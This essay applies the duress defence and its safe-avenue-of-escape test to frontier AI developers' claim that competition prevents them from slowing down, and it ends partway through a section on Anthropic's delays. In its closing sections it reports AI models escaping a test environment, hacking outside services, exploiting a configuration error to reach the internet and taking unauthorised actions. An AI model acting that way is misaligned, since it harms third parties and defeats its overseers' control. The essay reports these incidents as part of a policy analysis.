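# Duress, safe avenues of escape and AI developers' duty to seek a coordinated slowdown

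## The excuse to be judged

Duress is a defence in criminal law. It excuses a defendant who did wrong because of a threat that a reasonable person would not have resisted. The defence fails if the defendant had a safe avenue of escape, meaning a reasonable way to avoid both the threatened harm and the wrongful act.

Some companies that build advanced AI defend their speed in much the same way. They agree that the work is dangerous and that going slower would be safer. But they argue that their rivals would build dangerous AI anyway, so a company that stopped alone would only change who is in the lead. This argument is the race excuse. The law of duress is useful for judging it morally, because judges have spent centuries on people who did something wrong and said they had no choice. The law does not settle whether any of these companies is to blame, and none of them is on trial for racing.

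### What the developers say

The companies in question are frontier developers, which build the most capable AI models. The best known are American: OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude), Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. Much of their current worry is about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little or no human work. Nobody had reached that point by June 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, but Claude was already writing more than 80% of the code the company added to its codebase.

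The two recurring remedies are a pause, which temporarily stops the training or development of more capable models, and pacing, which slows the growth of capabilities without stopping it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, uses the word "pace" this way in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026): companies keep training, but take enough time to make their models safe and let outsiders verify this. The difference matters for the excuse because a developer that could not have paused might still have been able to slow down.

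Developers can now respectably favour slowing down. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes how the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September 2026. Nothing physical prevents a slowdown, and *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) points out that the leading companies could in theory slow their progress at any time. The race excuse is about what would happen if they did.

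The reasoning is older than most of the companies' products. In May 2015, some months before the founding of OpenAI, its future chief executive Sam Altman wrote to Musk about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. Altman thought almost certainly not. If it was going to happen anyway, the email went on, it seemed good for someone other than Google to do it first. (The exchange appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*.)

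Anthropic has since made this argument most fully. It concedes that one developer could pause immediately, but says that doing so "would change who the front-runner is" and would not start the wider deliberation it thinks is missing. If a slowdown only let the least cautious developers catch up, everyone could end up less safe. The same reasoning led Anthropic in 2026 to drop its voluntary commitment to reduce the catastrophic risk from its own models to an acceptable level regardless of what other developers did. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others pressed on without strong safeguards, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, said in an interview quoted by PC Gamer that unilateral commitments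 made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Anthropic writes in the policy that the situation it describes "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for. So when this version took effect in July 2026, the company was offering as its excuse a threat that it expected but did not yet face.

Anthropic is not alone in this. OpenAI wrote in June 2026 that the incentives of commercial and national competition "are hard to escape". Semafor reported that Amodei and the head of Google DeepMind had both said that year that a slower pace would be safer, but that they could not slow down unilaterally. About 1,200 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes each company and each country as under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools that deliberate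 pacing would need, but did not ask for a pause. Fortune (2026) lists Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signatories.

### Duress, necessity and the way out

Suppose two robbers get into a stranger's car, point a gun at the driver and demand to be taken to the bank. The driver obeys. Helping robbers is a crime, and the driver knew what was going on, yet few people would want the driver punished. Real defendants have pleaded duress. The encyclopedia entry *Excuse* mentions the driver of a getaway car in a terrorist killing, and traces the defence back to Roman law.

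The driver has an excuse, which is a reason not to blame someone for an act that was still wrong. A justification is stronger because it makes the act right. Someone who hits an attacker in self-defence has a justification and need not regret the blow. The driver helped to rob innocent people, and that act "remains wrong", as the Supreme Court of Canada put it in *R. v. Ryan* (2013). The law excuses the driver because there was realistically no other choice.

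Necessity is closely related to duress. It is a defence for someone who did wrong to avoid a greater harm arising from circumstances. If the same driver had met no robbers, but had found a badly injured cyclist and sped to the hospital, the defence would be necessity. Traditionally, as the U.S. Supreme Court explained in *United States v. Bailey*, duress comes from other people and necessity from physical forces, though modern courts have tended to blur the distinction. Lawyers also disagree about whether necessity excuses an act or justifies it.

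In the robbery example, the robbers walk into the bank and leave the driver alone in the car, with the keys in the ignition and a police station across the road. If the driver could leave safely but waits for them, the driver is helping by choice and not because of the gun. The escape condition exists to exclude such cases. Without it, a threat made at nine in the morning would excuse whatever the victim did for the rest of the day. Crossing the road to the police station would be recourse to authorities, which means going to the police, a court or a government for protection instead of giving in.

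The way out must avert the threatened harm. If the robbers had taken the driver's daughter into the bank as a hostage, driving off would avoid the crime but leave her in danger. Developers make a similar argument about pausing alone, which would keep them from building dangerous AI themselves but wouldn't stop it from arriving.

### Fitting the excuse to the developers

For an AI developer, the wrongful act is building AI more capable than anyone yet knows how to make safe, and doing so faster than it would choose to if it had no rivals. Some people deny that this is wrong, and on their view no excuse is needed. The threat is whatever will happen if the developer stops, and its rivals play the role of the robbers. An escape would be any reasonable way for the developer to stop or slow down without the threat coming true. The four obvious candidates are slowing alone, agreeing with rivals,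 going to government, and supporting an international agreement.

The analogy is imperfect because the robbers want the driver to drive, whereas a developer's rivals demand nothing of it and would presumably be glad if it gave up. A plea of duress would therefore fail in a Canadian court, since the Supreme Court of Canada limits the defence to threats that someone makes in order to compel the offence. Competitive pressure looks more like a circumstance, and so more like necessity. The distinction hardly matters here because, according to the U.S. Supreme Court, the plea fails under any definition of either defence if there was a reasonable, legal alternative to breaking the law.

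Developers do not always make clear whether they are offering an excuse or a justification. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the character Anthropic wants its model to have, contains some of each. Anthropic writes that a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would probably approach AI with more caution and less commercial pressure, which sounds like an excuse. It also calls its strategy a bet that taking part and shaping the technology is better than abstaining, which is a justification if the bet is sound. It adds, "We take full responsibility for our actions regardless," but a person can say that and still ask for understanding. On either reading, we still need to ask whether the developer had a safe avenue of escape, because taking part is hardly the right choice if a better one was available.

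Duress has other elements, which we can grant for the sake of argument. These include how grave and near the threat must be, and whether the person knowingly exposed themselves to it, like a driver who joins a gang and later complains of its threats. Altman's 2015 email would bear on the second, since he saw the race coming and was proposing to enter it.

### Two threats, two kinds of escape

The main mismatch is harder to set aside. The driver faces one threat, but developers who say they cannot stop may have either of two in mind.

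One threat is to the firm itself, which may lose customers, investors, staff and its place at the front if it slows alone. The sums are very large. Huamani and Chan describe Anthropic and OpenAI as racing towards stock market listings that could break records, though OpenAI has said it will not go public this year. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* compares this pressure to a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off cooperating but each does better individually by refusing. If the comparison is exact, it weakens the excuse, because in a true prisoner's dilemma each player gains by carrying on even when all the others stop. A driver coerced by robbers would go home if they vanished, but a developer whose rivals vanished might see a chance to win outright, in which case it is moved by temptation as much as by threat. Anthropic admits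 that the incentive to cheat on a joint pause would be enormous, but says it expects it would slow or pause if others near the frontier verifiably did the same, which amounts to claiming that it is more like the driver.

The other threat is that a less careful developer will harm the world. This threat appears in Anthropic's policy, and in Altman's email if Google is taken to be the less careful developer. It also underlies the fear, which Axios reports among American labs and policymakers, that a unilateral slowdown would hand the frontier to China. It is a much weightier excuse than lost revenue, but it is open to a different kind of doubt. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, observes that each lab might believe itself more careful than its competitors and conclude that it should keep going. They cannot all be right, and the least careful lab would have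 to look outside the group for a worse developer.

What counts as an escape depends on which threat the developer means. If the threat is a loss to the firm, an escape has to protect the firm, and a rule that slowed all its competitors equally would do that. If the threat is harm from a worse builder, an escape has to restrain that builder or leave the lead with someone no worse, whatever happens to the developer itself. Suppose the runner-up is just as careful as the leader. If the leader pauses alone, it loses a great deal of money but the world is no worse off, so the pause is an escape from the second threat but not from the first. A law that slowed every American company and no Chinese one could relieve an American developer of most of its fear of American competitors, but it would not help if the developer's real worry was a reckless developer in China. Showing that a pause would change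 the front-runner is therefore not enough to establish the second threat, which also requires the new front-runner to be worse.

When Anthropic writes that responsible developers would lose their ability to do safety research, it presents a loss to the firm as a harm to the world. That may be correct, depending on how much the research protects people and whether it would really stop, but a company has an obvious interest in rating its own usefulness highly. The excuse can also spread to other companies. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by a research centre on AI governance, welcomes the policy's honesty about constraints but raises the concern that other companies will use it to justify weakening their own commitments. If they did, each would become a little more like the careless rival that the others say they fear.

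Anyone judging the race excuse must therefore first identify the threat the developer relies on, then establish what the test requires of a way out and how sure a person must be that it would work. The next question is whether the developer could have slowed down alone. If it could not, the assessor must decide whether an escape counts when it needs other people's consent. If it does, the developer had a duty to seek coordination, meaning a duty to try to bring about an agreement that no single developer can produce. A developer may answer with the futility defence, the claim that a way out need not be tried because it was bound to fail, and the assessor must decide whether that excuses not trying. Finally, the assessor must examine what the developer actually tried with governments, with its rivals and in support of an international agreement, and how seriously it tried. Antitrust law, which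 forbids competitors to agree to restrict competition, may stand in the way of efforts with rivals.

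## The legal test: was there a reasonable way out?

Judges have rejected the excuse of duress when the defendant could easily have got away, and have accepted it when every way out was dangerous. Most disputed cases fall somewhere in between. In the English case *R v Gill* (1963), a man on trial for stealing his employer's lorry said that others had threatened him with violence if he did not take it. The Court of Criminal Appeal doubted that he could plead duress, because the men had left him alone outside the employer's yard and he could have raised the alarm.

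### Two frightened witnesses

The Court of Appeal faced a harder case in *R v Hudson and Taylor* (1971). Linda Hudson, who was 17, and Elaine Taylor, who was 19, were the main prosecution witnesses at the trial of a man named Wright for wounding someone in a Salford pub. Soon after the fight, a group of men warned Hudson that they would find her and cut her up if she gave evidence against Wright. One of them, Farrell, had a reputation for violence. Hudson told Taylor about the warning, and Taylor had heard similar things from other girls. When the two arrived at the trial, about four months after the fight, Farrell was sitting in the public gallery. Both failed to identify Wright, who went free, and the Crown then prosecuted them for perjury.

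The judge at the perjury trial told the jury that duress could not help the defendants. He said nobody could have carried out the threat in the courtroom, where there was a judge to protect them and the police were present.

The Court of Appeal quashed the convictions. It thought a delay of a few hours did not make the threat less compelling, since Farrell's group could still carry it out in the streets of Salford that night. The prosecution also argued that the two should have asked the police for protection, at court or beforehand. The judges thought this went too far, because it would have applied whether or not the police could protect the person threatened. It would also have limited the defence to people who were held captive by the threatener or had no time to reach the police.

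The court replaced it with a more flexible rule. The defendant can no longer rely on the threat if the prosecution proves that he failed to take an opportunity "reasonably open to him" to make the threat ineffective. In deciding whether the opportunity was reasonably open, the jury should consider the defendant's age and circumstances and any risk in taking it. Prosecutors in England and Wales still use this rule, which appears almost word for word in the Crown Prosecution Service's *Defences* (2018).

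The judges held that a jury should have decided whether Hudson and Taylor had a way out. They quashed the convictions without ordering a retrial, so the question was never decided. They also limited the defence by saying that nobody may commit a crime merely for peace of mind, to be rid of a threat hanging over them.

### Lord Bingham's objection

The House of Lords took a much stricter line in *R v Hasan* (2005). Aytach Hasan had worked as a driver and minder for a woman who ran an escort agency. In January 2000 he broke into a house with a knife and tried to steal the contents of a safe. He said that the woman's boyfriend, who boasted of three recent murders, had threatened to harm him and his family if he refused, and had sent a man with a gun to make sure he did it. According to the Court of Appeal's earlier judgment in the case, *R v Z* (2003), which kept the names secret, Hasan testified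 that he had no chance to go to the police and that they could not have protected all his family.

The trial judge gave the jury four questions about duress. One was whether Hasan could have avoided acting as he did without harm coming to his family. The jury convicted him, the Court of Appeal quashed the conviction, and the House of Lords restored it. According to e-lawresources' case note *R v Hasan*, the Lords also insisted that whether the defendant could have taken evasive action is a separate question from whether a reasonable person would have given in to the threat.

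Lord Bingham, who gave the leading speech on duress, thought earlier courts had weakened the escape condition too much. He wanted judges to tell juries that if the defendant did not expect the harm to follow immediately or almost immediately, there might be "little if any room for doubt" that he could have gone to the police or taken some other evasive action. He understood the sympathy for Hudson and Taylor but could not accept that a witness in a Crown Court had no chance to avoid complying with a threat that nobody could carry out there and then. He also thought that a man who robbed a bank because his drug supplier had threatened to kill him had time to get help, since the supplier would not have acted until the following day.

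Lord Bingham's argument is about time, whereas the 1971 court was mostly concerned with protection. A delay helps someone under threat only if they can use it to become safer. He does not explain what would have protected the two young women on their way home, or in the weeks after the trial. But the 1971 rule makes it easier for a defendant who never went to the police to claim that they would have been no use.

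The Court of Appeal followed Lord Bingham in a much easier case, *R v Batchelor* (2013). William Batchelor owned a property company that claimed tax refunds on invoices, most of which he had made up, and the tax authority paid out almost £675,000. He said that armed men had beaten him in Monaco, demanded money and shown him a photograph of his children. He admitted that he could have gone to the police but said that the threats had made him unwilling to do so. The court said that he could have gone at any time in two and a half years, while he was travelling in and out of Britain, and that the judge had been right not to let the jury consider duress. Batchelor had also spent most of the money on his business and himself, which weakened his case.

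A threat can also deter someone from using the way out rather than pressure them to commit the crime. In *Regina v Dean Paul Hammond* (Court of Appeal, 2013), a prisoner walked out of Leyhill prison and said he had done so under duress. Another inmate had been making unwanted sexual advances and had warned that if Hammond reported him, he would have Hammond "taken care of". Hammond told the police that he could not go to the prison staff because the man was a friend of the governor. The court assumed that all of this was true and still rejected the defence. The threat to have Hammond hurt depended on his complaining, and he had not complained. He was escaping the advances, which the court considered very far from a threat of death or serious injury.

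The Crown Prosecution Service discusses Hammond's case under the heading of failure to seek police protection, but that failure did not decide the case. The threat removed one way out, but it did not force him to commit the crime. A developer could make a similar mistake if it argued that calling for regulation would annoy its investors. Their annoyance would be a drawback of one way out, and would not in itself show that anything compelled the developer to race.

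Some English judges have recognised that waiting for danger to become immediate can be foolish. Ireland's Law Reform Commission (2006), comparing duress law across several countries, describes a group who hijacked a plane at Khartoum in 1996 because they feared deportation to Iraq. The trial judge thought the danger too distant for duress. The Court of Appeal quashed the convictions, remarking that if Anne Frank had stolen a car to leave Amsterdam, English law would not have required her to wait for the Gestapo to knock on the door. The Irish commission agreed, and provisionally recommended that the threatened harm should have to be imminent, meaning close, but not necessarily immediate.

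### Canada's safe avenue of escape

In Canada, the escape condition developed partly through a necessity case, *Perka v. The Queen* (1984). The crew were smuggling cannabis by sea from Colombia to Alaska when engine trouble and bad weather drove them to the coast of Vancouver Island, where they unloaded the cargo and police arrested them. They said they had never meant to bring drugs into Canada and had come ashore to save their lives. The Supreme Court of Canada held that someone who has a reasonable legal alternative to breaking the law chooses to break it, and so cannot use necessity as an excuse. It upheld an order for a new trial because the trial judge had not asked the jury to consider whether the crew had such an alternative.

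The Canadian statute on duress excused only people who faced a threat of immediate death or injury from someone present at the crime. It had no separate escape condition, and one was almost unnecessary, because a person with a gun at their back usually cannot escape. But the statute also left out people such as Marijana Ruzic. As the Supreme Court of Canada recounts in its judgment on Nicole Ryan, Ruzic carried heroin from Belgrade to Toronto because a man in Serbia had threatened to harm her mother. Ruzic said the Serbian police could not protect her mother.

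In *R. v. Ruzic* (2001) the court upheld her acquittal and struck out the requirements of immediacy and presence, holding that convicting people who had no realistic choice violated the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms. The defence then depended mainly on the common-law condition that there be no safe avenue of escape. Telling a customs officer everything when she landed in Toronto might have protected Ruzic, but a Canadian officer could not have guarded her mother in Belgrade, so confessing at the airport was not a safe avenue of escape.

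By the time of *Ryan*, "no safe avenue of escape" was a named element of the defence, and the court explained that it is judged by a "modified objective" standard. A court asks whether a reasonable person in the same situation, with the same personal characteristics and experience, would have concluded that there was no safe avenue of escape or legal alternative. If that person would have seen a way out, the defence fails, even if the defendant sincerely saw none. The *Ryan* court described this as a practical assessment that must not allow excuses nobody can check.

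Timing is part of the same inquiry in Canada. A close connection in time between the threat and the harm helps show that the person had no other option. But the law does not separately require the harm to be immediate, and Ruzic's journey took several days.

Ryan lost on a different point, because her husband's threats were not meant to make her commit a crime. He had terrorised her and their daughter, and she tried to hire a man to kill him who turned out to be an undercover police officer. The court found it disquieting that the authorities had apparently been much quicker to protect the husband than to respond to her requests for help, and this was one of its reasons for halting the proceedings instead of ordering a new trial. Her case suggests that official help may not be available even when an office is supposed to provide it.

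The court also drew on *R. v. Li*, in which the accused had approached a criminal gang and later said that the gang had threatened them. They argued that calling the local police would have been useless because they feared for their families in China and elsewhere. The Ontario Court of Appeal replied that a court should remember that the accused had approached the gang, and that the gang had offered to cancel debts as well as making threats. We have set aside whether developers brought the race on themselves, but the offer to cancel debts raises a separate issue, because a person who gains by giving in to a threat may not look very hard for a way out.

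### The American duty to go back

In *United States v. Bailey* (1980), four prisoners climbed out of a window of a jail in Washington, D.C., and stayed free for one to three and a half months. They described fires in the jail, and beatings and death threats from guards. The U.S. Supreme Court did not need to decide whether leaving was excusable. It held that escape is a continuing offence, so a prisoner needs an excuse for staying away as well as for leaving. To be excused, a prisoner must offer evidence of a genuine effort to surrender as soon as the duress or necessity had lost its force.

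Bailey testified that he had someone telephone the jail several times but did not give himself up because he was still under threat of death. The court found such vague statements of good intentions inadequate, so the jury did not need to hear the defence. Justice Blackmun, dissenting, agreed that an escaped prisoner must justify staying away but denied that trying to surrender was the only way to do so. He had a point, since for these prisoners surrender could mean returning to the jail they said they had fled in fear. The majority was more convincing in holding that a threat no longer excuses someone once it has lifted.

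The Model Penal Code, an influential set of model criminal laws that the American Law Institute published in 1962, has no separate escape requirement. It excuses someone who was coerced by the use or threat of unlawful force that "a person of reasonable firmness in his situation" would have been unable to resist. The Law Reform Commission reports that the drafters meant juries to consider factors such as size, strength, age and health, but not temperament, and did not require the threat to be imminent.

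A person who ignored an obvious way out would usually lose under the Code too, because a reasonably firm person would have taken it. But under the Code a jury weighs the way out as one fact among several, and could decide that a terrible threat would have made even a steady person overlook a modest chance of escape. Under the English and Canadian rules, a reasonable way out defeats the defence however terrible the threat was. This stricter approach is more useful for judging companies, because they don't panic like a person at gunpoint and can take months over a decision.

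### German law and the law of states

Section 35 of the German Criminal Code excuses a person who breaks the law to avert a present danger to life, limb or liberty only if there was no other way to avert it. The danger must be to that person, a relative or someone else close to them. Even then, the excuse does not apply if the person can reasonably be expected to put up with the danger, for example because they caused it or because they have a special legal duty to face it, as soldiers and firefighters do.

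International law has a comparable rule for states that break their obligations. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, states this rule in Article 25 of its articles on state responsibility (2001). A state may plead necessity only if its act was the "only way" to safeguard an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril. The act must also not seriously impair an essential interest of the states to which the obligation is owed or of the international community as a whole, and the state must not have contributed to the situation.

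The International Court of Justice had already applied an earlier draft of this rule in the Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros case (1997). Hungary and Czechoslovakia had agreed by treaty in 1977 to build a system of dams on the Danube. Hungary stopped work in 1989, saying that the project threatened the environment and Budapest's drinking water. The court accepted that Hungary's environmental concerns involved an essential interest, but found that the dangers were too uncertain and too distant, and that Hungary had other options. Hungary could have put gravel into the river below the dam to limit erosion of the riverbed, and treated the river water before people drank it. The court counted these measures as alternatives even though they would have cost more.

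The commission's commentary on Article 25 therefore excludes the plea if another lawful course was available, even a more costly or less convenient one. The commentary counts cooperation with other states and action through international organisations as possible courses, so a government cannot consider only what it could have done alone.

"Only way" is a stricter standard than "reasonable way". It would be too strict for a frightened teenager, who could nearly always have done something else, but it is easier to defend for a government with ministries, engineers and years to prepare. A large AI company falls somewhere between the two, but its ability to investigate its options is closer to a government's, and the comparison with ordinary duress should take account of that.

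### Where the systems disagree

Legal systems differ on who must prove whether there was a way out. In England, the defendant must produce enough evidence to raise duress, and the prosecution must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. The court explained this approach in *Gill*, and the CPS still follows it. In Canada, the prosecution also bears the final burden. In U.S. federal cases, the defendant normally has to prove duress on the balance of probabilities, as the Supreme Court held in *Dixon v. United States* (2006). A country that pleads necessity must also prove it.

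The English approach protects people the state wants to punish, and that protection is less needed when nobody is on trial. Developers also know far more than outsiders about which alternatives they tried. So it seems fair to expect a company that offers the race excuse to produce some evidence about its alternatives, and then to expect critics to answer that evidence with more than suspicion.

Legal systems also disagree about sincere mistakes, such as an honest but foolish belief that all the doors are locked. The Law Reform Commission reports that in New Zealand a genuine belief in the threat is enough, even if it is unreasonable. England requires the belief to be both genuine and reasonable, and Lord Bingham saw no reason to relax that requirement. Germany has an intermediate rule. Someone who wrongly believes in circumstances that would have excused them escapes punishment if the mistake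 was unavoidable, and receives a reduced sentence if they could have avoided it.

The argument for excusing honest mistakes is that a person who gives in to an imaginary fear may be stupid but is no more wicked than someone whose fear is well founded. But the victim of a crime committed under duress is usually innocent, and it is hard to tell them that the defendant did not check. Unreasonable beliefs can also be blameworthy in themselves. The Irish commission's example is someone who thinks a person violent purely because of their race. The commission recommended judging the belief by what an ordinary person with the defendant's characteristics would reasonably have believed. A company with policy staff, lawyers and access to ministers would struggle to plead ignorance under that test.

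The most important disagreement is about how much danger a person must accept to escape. In 1977 the Law Commission for England and Wales proposed that a person with a real chance to seek official protection should lose the defence even if the protection would not have worked, but it abandoned that proposal in 1993. The Law Reform Commission of Victoria, in Australia, recommended in 1977 that the defence remain open to people who believed that official protection would be ineffective. The Irish commission thought such a belief was central to whether someone was free to act, and gave domestic violence as an example of where official help may well be ineffective. But it also feared that people would misuse the defence, and provisionally recommended a compromise in which people under threat should seek official protection if possible, but would not automatically lose the defence if they failed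 to do so.

That compromise is sensible, because a strict duty to go to the police would punish people for failing to do something useless or dangerous, while having no duty would let them decide in advance that the police were useless. American courts faced the same problem in *People v. Lovercamp* and *United States v. Contento-Pachon*, where defendants said that asking for help would have been futile. None of these rules requires a way out to be free of risk, and the Danube case shows that expense alone does not make one unavailable.

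### Five questions

These rules do not add up to a single legal test, but most of what they have in common fits into five questions:

1. Did a way out exist that would have avoided both the threatened harm and the wrongful act?
2. Did the person know of it, or should they have known?
3. Was it reasonably safe?
4. Was there time to take it?
5. Did the duty to leave continue after the wrongful act began?

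The excuse of duress fails if the person had time to take a reasonably safe way out that they should have known about. The question about a continuing duty applies even to someone who had no way out at the start, because they may lose a good excuse later.

Hudson and Taylor had two possible ways out. They could have gone to the police before the trial, or told the judge about the threats when they were called to testify. Either would have allowed them to avoid lying, but we do not know whether either would have stopped Farrell. The judge at their later perjury trial thought it enough that police had been in the courtroom when they testified, so the prosecution never had to show what the two could have done outside the courtroom.

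They must have known that they could ask for help, since there were police officers at court, but they may not have known how much help they would get. A 17-year-old has little idea what the police can do for a frightened witness, and under the 1971 rule a jury could take her age into account. Hudson also had months to ask for help, since she received the warning soon after the fight in April and the trial was in August. Lord Bingham would regard that as close to decisive, and the Irish commission thought judging people by an objective standard would nearly always rule out duress as a defence to perjury.

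The case therefore depends on whether the police could have protected the two women. If the police could have arrested Farrell for threatening a witness and kept the women safe until the danger had passed, the women had a reasonable way out and their excuse fails. If the police could only have driven them home, it probably succeeds. Because there is so little evidence about this, the burden of proof might decide the case. An English prosecutor would have to prove that protection was reasonably available, and might well fail. In an American federal court, Hudson and Taylor would have to prove that it was not, and they might also fail.

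The witnesses' perjury was over once they had given their evidence, so their legal excuse did not depend on what they did next. They may still have had a moral duty to do more. If Farrell had gone to prison a month later, we would expect them to go to the police and correct their evidence. An escaped prisoner, by contrast, commits the offence for as long as he stays away. A developer is more like the prisoner, because it decides again with each new model whether to carry on, and a way out that was closed when it trained the last one may have opened since.

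## Could a developer slow down alone?

Slowing alone is the only way out that needs nobody else's consent. A developer would not have to persuade a rival, wait for a law or trust a foreign government. It would also need no special authority to train its own next model more slowly. OpenAI argued in June 2026 that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must ultimately determine the rules for AI (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). That may be right about rules for a whole industry, but a company can slow its own training without setting those rules.

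Steven Sinofsky, who once ran Microsoft's Windows division, replied more bluntly that the companies "could just stop". They could, but that doesn't show that stopping would avert the threat.

### If the threat is lost business

A developer that fears losing its customers, its investors and its leading position could still give up the wrongful act tomorrow. Stopping would not protect the firm, but the excuse of duress fails anyway because criminal law does not normally accept lost profit as a sufficient threat. English courts require a threat of death or serious injury, and the German code requires a danger to life, limb or liberty. A butcher who sells bad meat because a cheaper competitor does may really be facing bankruptcy, but no court would call that duress, and the butcher would have to stop and bear the loss.

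We have assumed for the sake of argument that the threat to developers is grave enough. That assumption is reasonable when people's lives are at stake, but not when a developer would only lose revenue. Contract law does recognise "economic duress", which can release a business from an agreement that the other side extracted by illegitimate pressure, but it does not excuse the business for harming anyone else. Judges also distinguish economic duress from ordinary commercial pressure, such as competition from a better product.

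Most developers would probably say they are responding to both threats. The English Court of Appeal dealt with mixed motives in *R v Valderrama-Vega* (1985), where a cocaine smuggler said he was in financial trouble, that someone had threatened to reveal his homosexuality, and that he and his family faced death or injury. The court held that the threat of death did not have to be his only reason for acting, though the other pressures alone would not have excused him. A developer could likewise admit that it wants the money and still have an excuse, provided it would have slowed down had there been no danger from a worse builder.

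### If the threat is a worse builder

Stopping alone would end the developer's part in the danger, and to that extent Sinofsky's reply is good. Anthropic answers that the danger would remain, because a lone pause would only change which developer is in front. Kaplan told TIME, in an interview quoted by Futurism, that it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models". Anthropic's original safety policy, quoted by PC Gamer, had required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up.

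Amodei has said that in the summer of 2022 he decided not to release a powerful Anthropic model because he was worried about its risks. OpenAI released ChatGPT a few months later. Futurism treats the story as part of Anthropic's mythology. If it is accurate, it supports Anthropic's claim that slowing down alone is futile, since one company's restraint delayed the arrival of chatbots by only a few months. But it also suggests that restraint need not ruin a company, since Anthropic completed the largest initial public offering on record in November 2026, raising $81 billion according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

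A developer that could safely slow down is not excused for continuing just because another developer, no worse than itself, would take its place. Suppose a getaway driver could slip away safely, but the robbers would find another driver within a minute. The bank would lose the same money either way, but we would still blame the first driver for staying.

Amodei estimates, according to ABC News, that the leading American companies are usually within a few months of each other and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to twelve months. So if Anthropic stopped alone, another American company would probably take the lead and Chinese developers would still be behind. The fear of China is a reason not to stop the whole American industry, but it does not show that the company replacing Anthropic would be worse. To excuse its own refusal to stop, Anthropic would have to argue that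 OpenAI or Google DeepMind would handle the lead worse than it does.

Stopping might also slow the companies that carry on. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, concedes that being ahead "accelerates the field". He still defends being ahead because of what he calls the Race to the Top, in which a company with responsible practices attracts good staff and customers, and competitors copy those practices to win them back. He tells recruits to let the companies they turned down know which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies almost always become more interested in that practice.

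Amodei adds in a footnote that this still works to some extent, though less powerfully, for a company that is not in the lead. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz emphasizes that concession in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). He argues that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence to race to the top, which encourages others to do both, and that its idea of the top is "still woefully inadequate". If he is right, a developer has an option between leading and stopping. It could drop back to second place, train nothing more capable than its rivals had already released, and keep publishing its safety methods. It would have less influence but would no longer set the pace.

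Other critics want a complete stop and a public alarm. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, by the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), supports a proposal called Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness (SURA). Häggström counts Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin on his side and the writer Scott Alexander on the other. Raising awareness matters because Anthropic also says that a lone pause would not start the wider deliberation it wants. No frontier developer has tested that prediction by stopping. A company that gave up billions of dollars and explained why would be hard to accuse of marketing, though governments might still ignore it.

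Amodei says that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build AI first. But he also says he believes AI can be built safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Anthropic's rivals would presumably still be building AI in that case. So he accepts that his company should stop at some level of danger, whatever its rivals do, and he thinks it has not reached that level. His case for continuing is closer to a justification than to an excuse, because it depends on his confidence that Anthropic can build AI safely as well as on what competitors would do.

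### OpenAI's pauses

In July 2026, according to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, an AI company, along with four other services. OpenAI responded by pausing the use of its most advanced models for research tasks in which they could run code or use tools with internet access. It then let these tasks resume one at a time, as it found each safe to run.

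OpenAI announced a broader slowdown on 18 August. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, on the latest models the company meant to release. The largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold, while smaller runs and tests continued. OpenAI was responding to the Hugging Face attack and to early evidence that its forthcoming Astra model might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety framework.

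OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays" to its research, but gave no total. It did estimate that the new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored. That is a continuing expense of working more safely, and is little help in estimating what the two weeks cost.

OpenAI made the announcement without any promise from its closest rival. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that four days earlier, Anthropic had said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. Some people thought slowing down might even help OpenAI as a business. Several of its senior safety staff had already left, and Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued that more OpenAI researchers would have followed without a pause.

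A second pause ran from 20 September to 1 October, or 11 days according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). One of OpenAI's research models had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), and the company stopped training its most capable models. Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) reports that the company said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and expected to have to "hit pause" again.

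In August OpenAI had also slowed the release of Astra because, according to Axios, the company could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level. Altman said at the time that OpenAI's unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", meaning they did not reliably pursue the goals their developers intended. An unreliable model might have driven customers away, so OpenAI may have had commercial as well as moral reasons to delay it.

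### Anthropic's delays

Anthropic slowed some of its work over the summer, though it did not explain this until 1 September. After three incidents in which its models took unauthorised actions, it paused its riskier reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks, along with some hacking tests. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that it also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work while product teams stopped developing new features. Most of the training had resumed by the time of the announcement.

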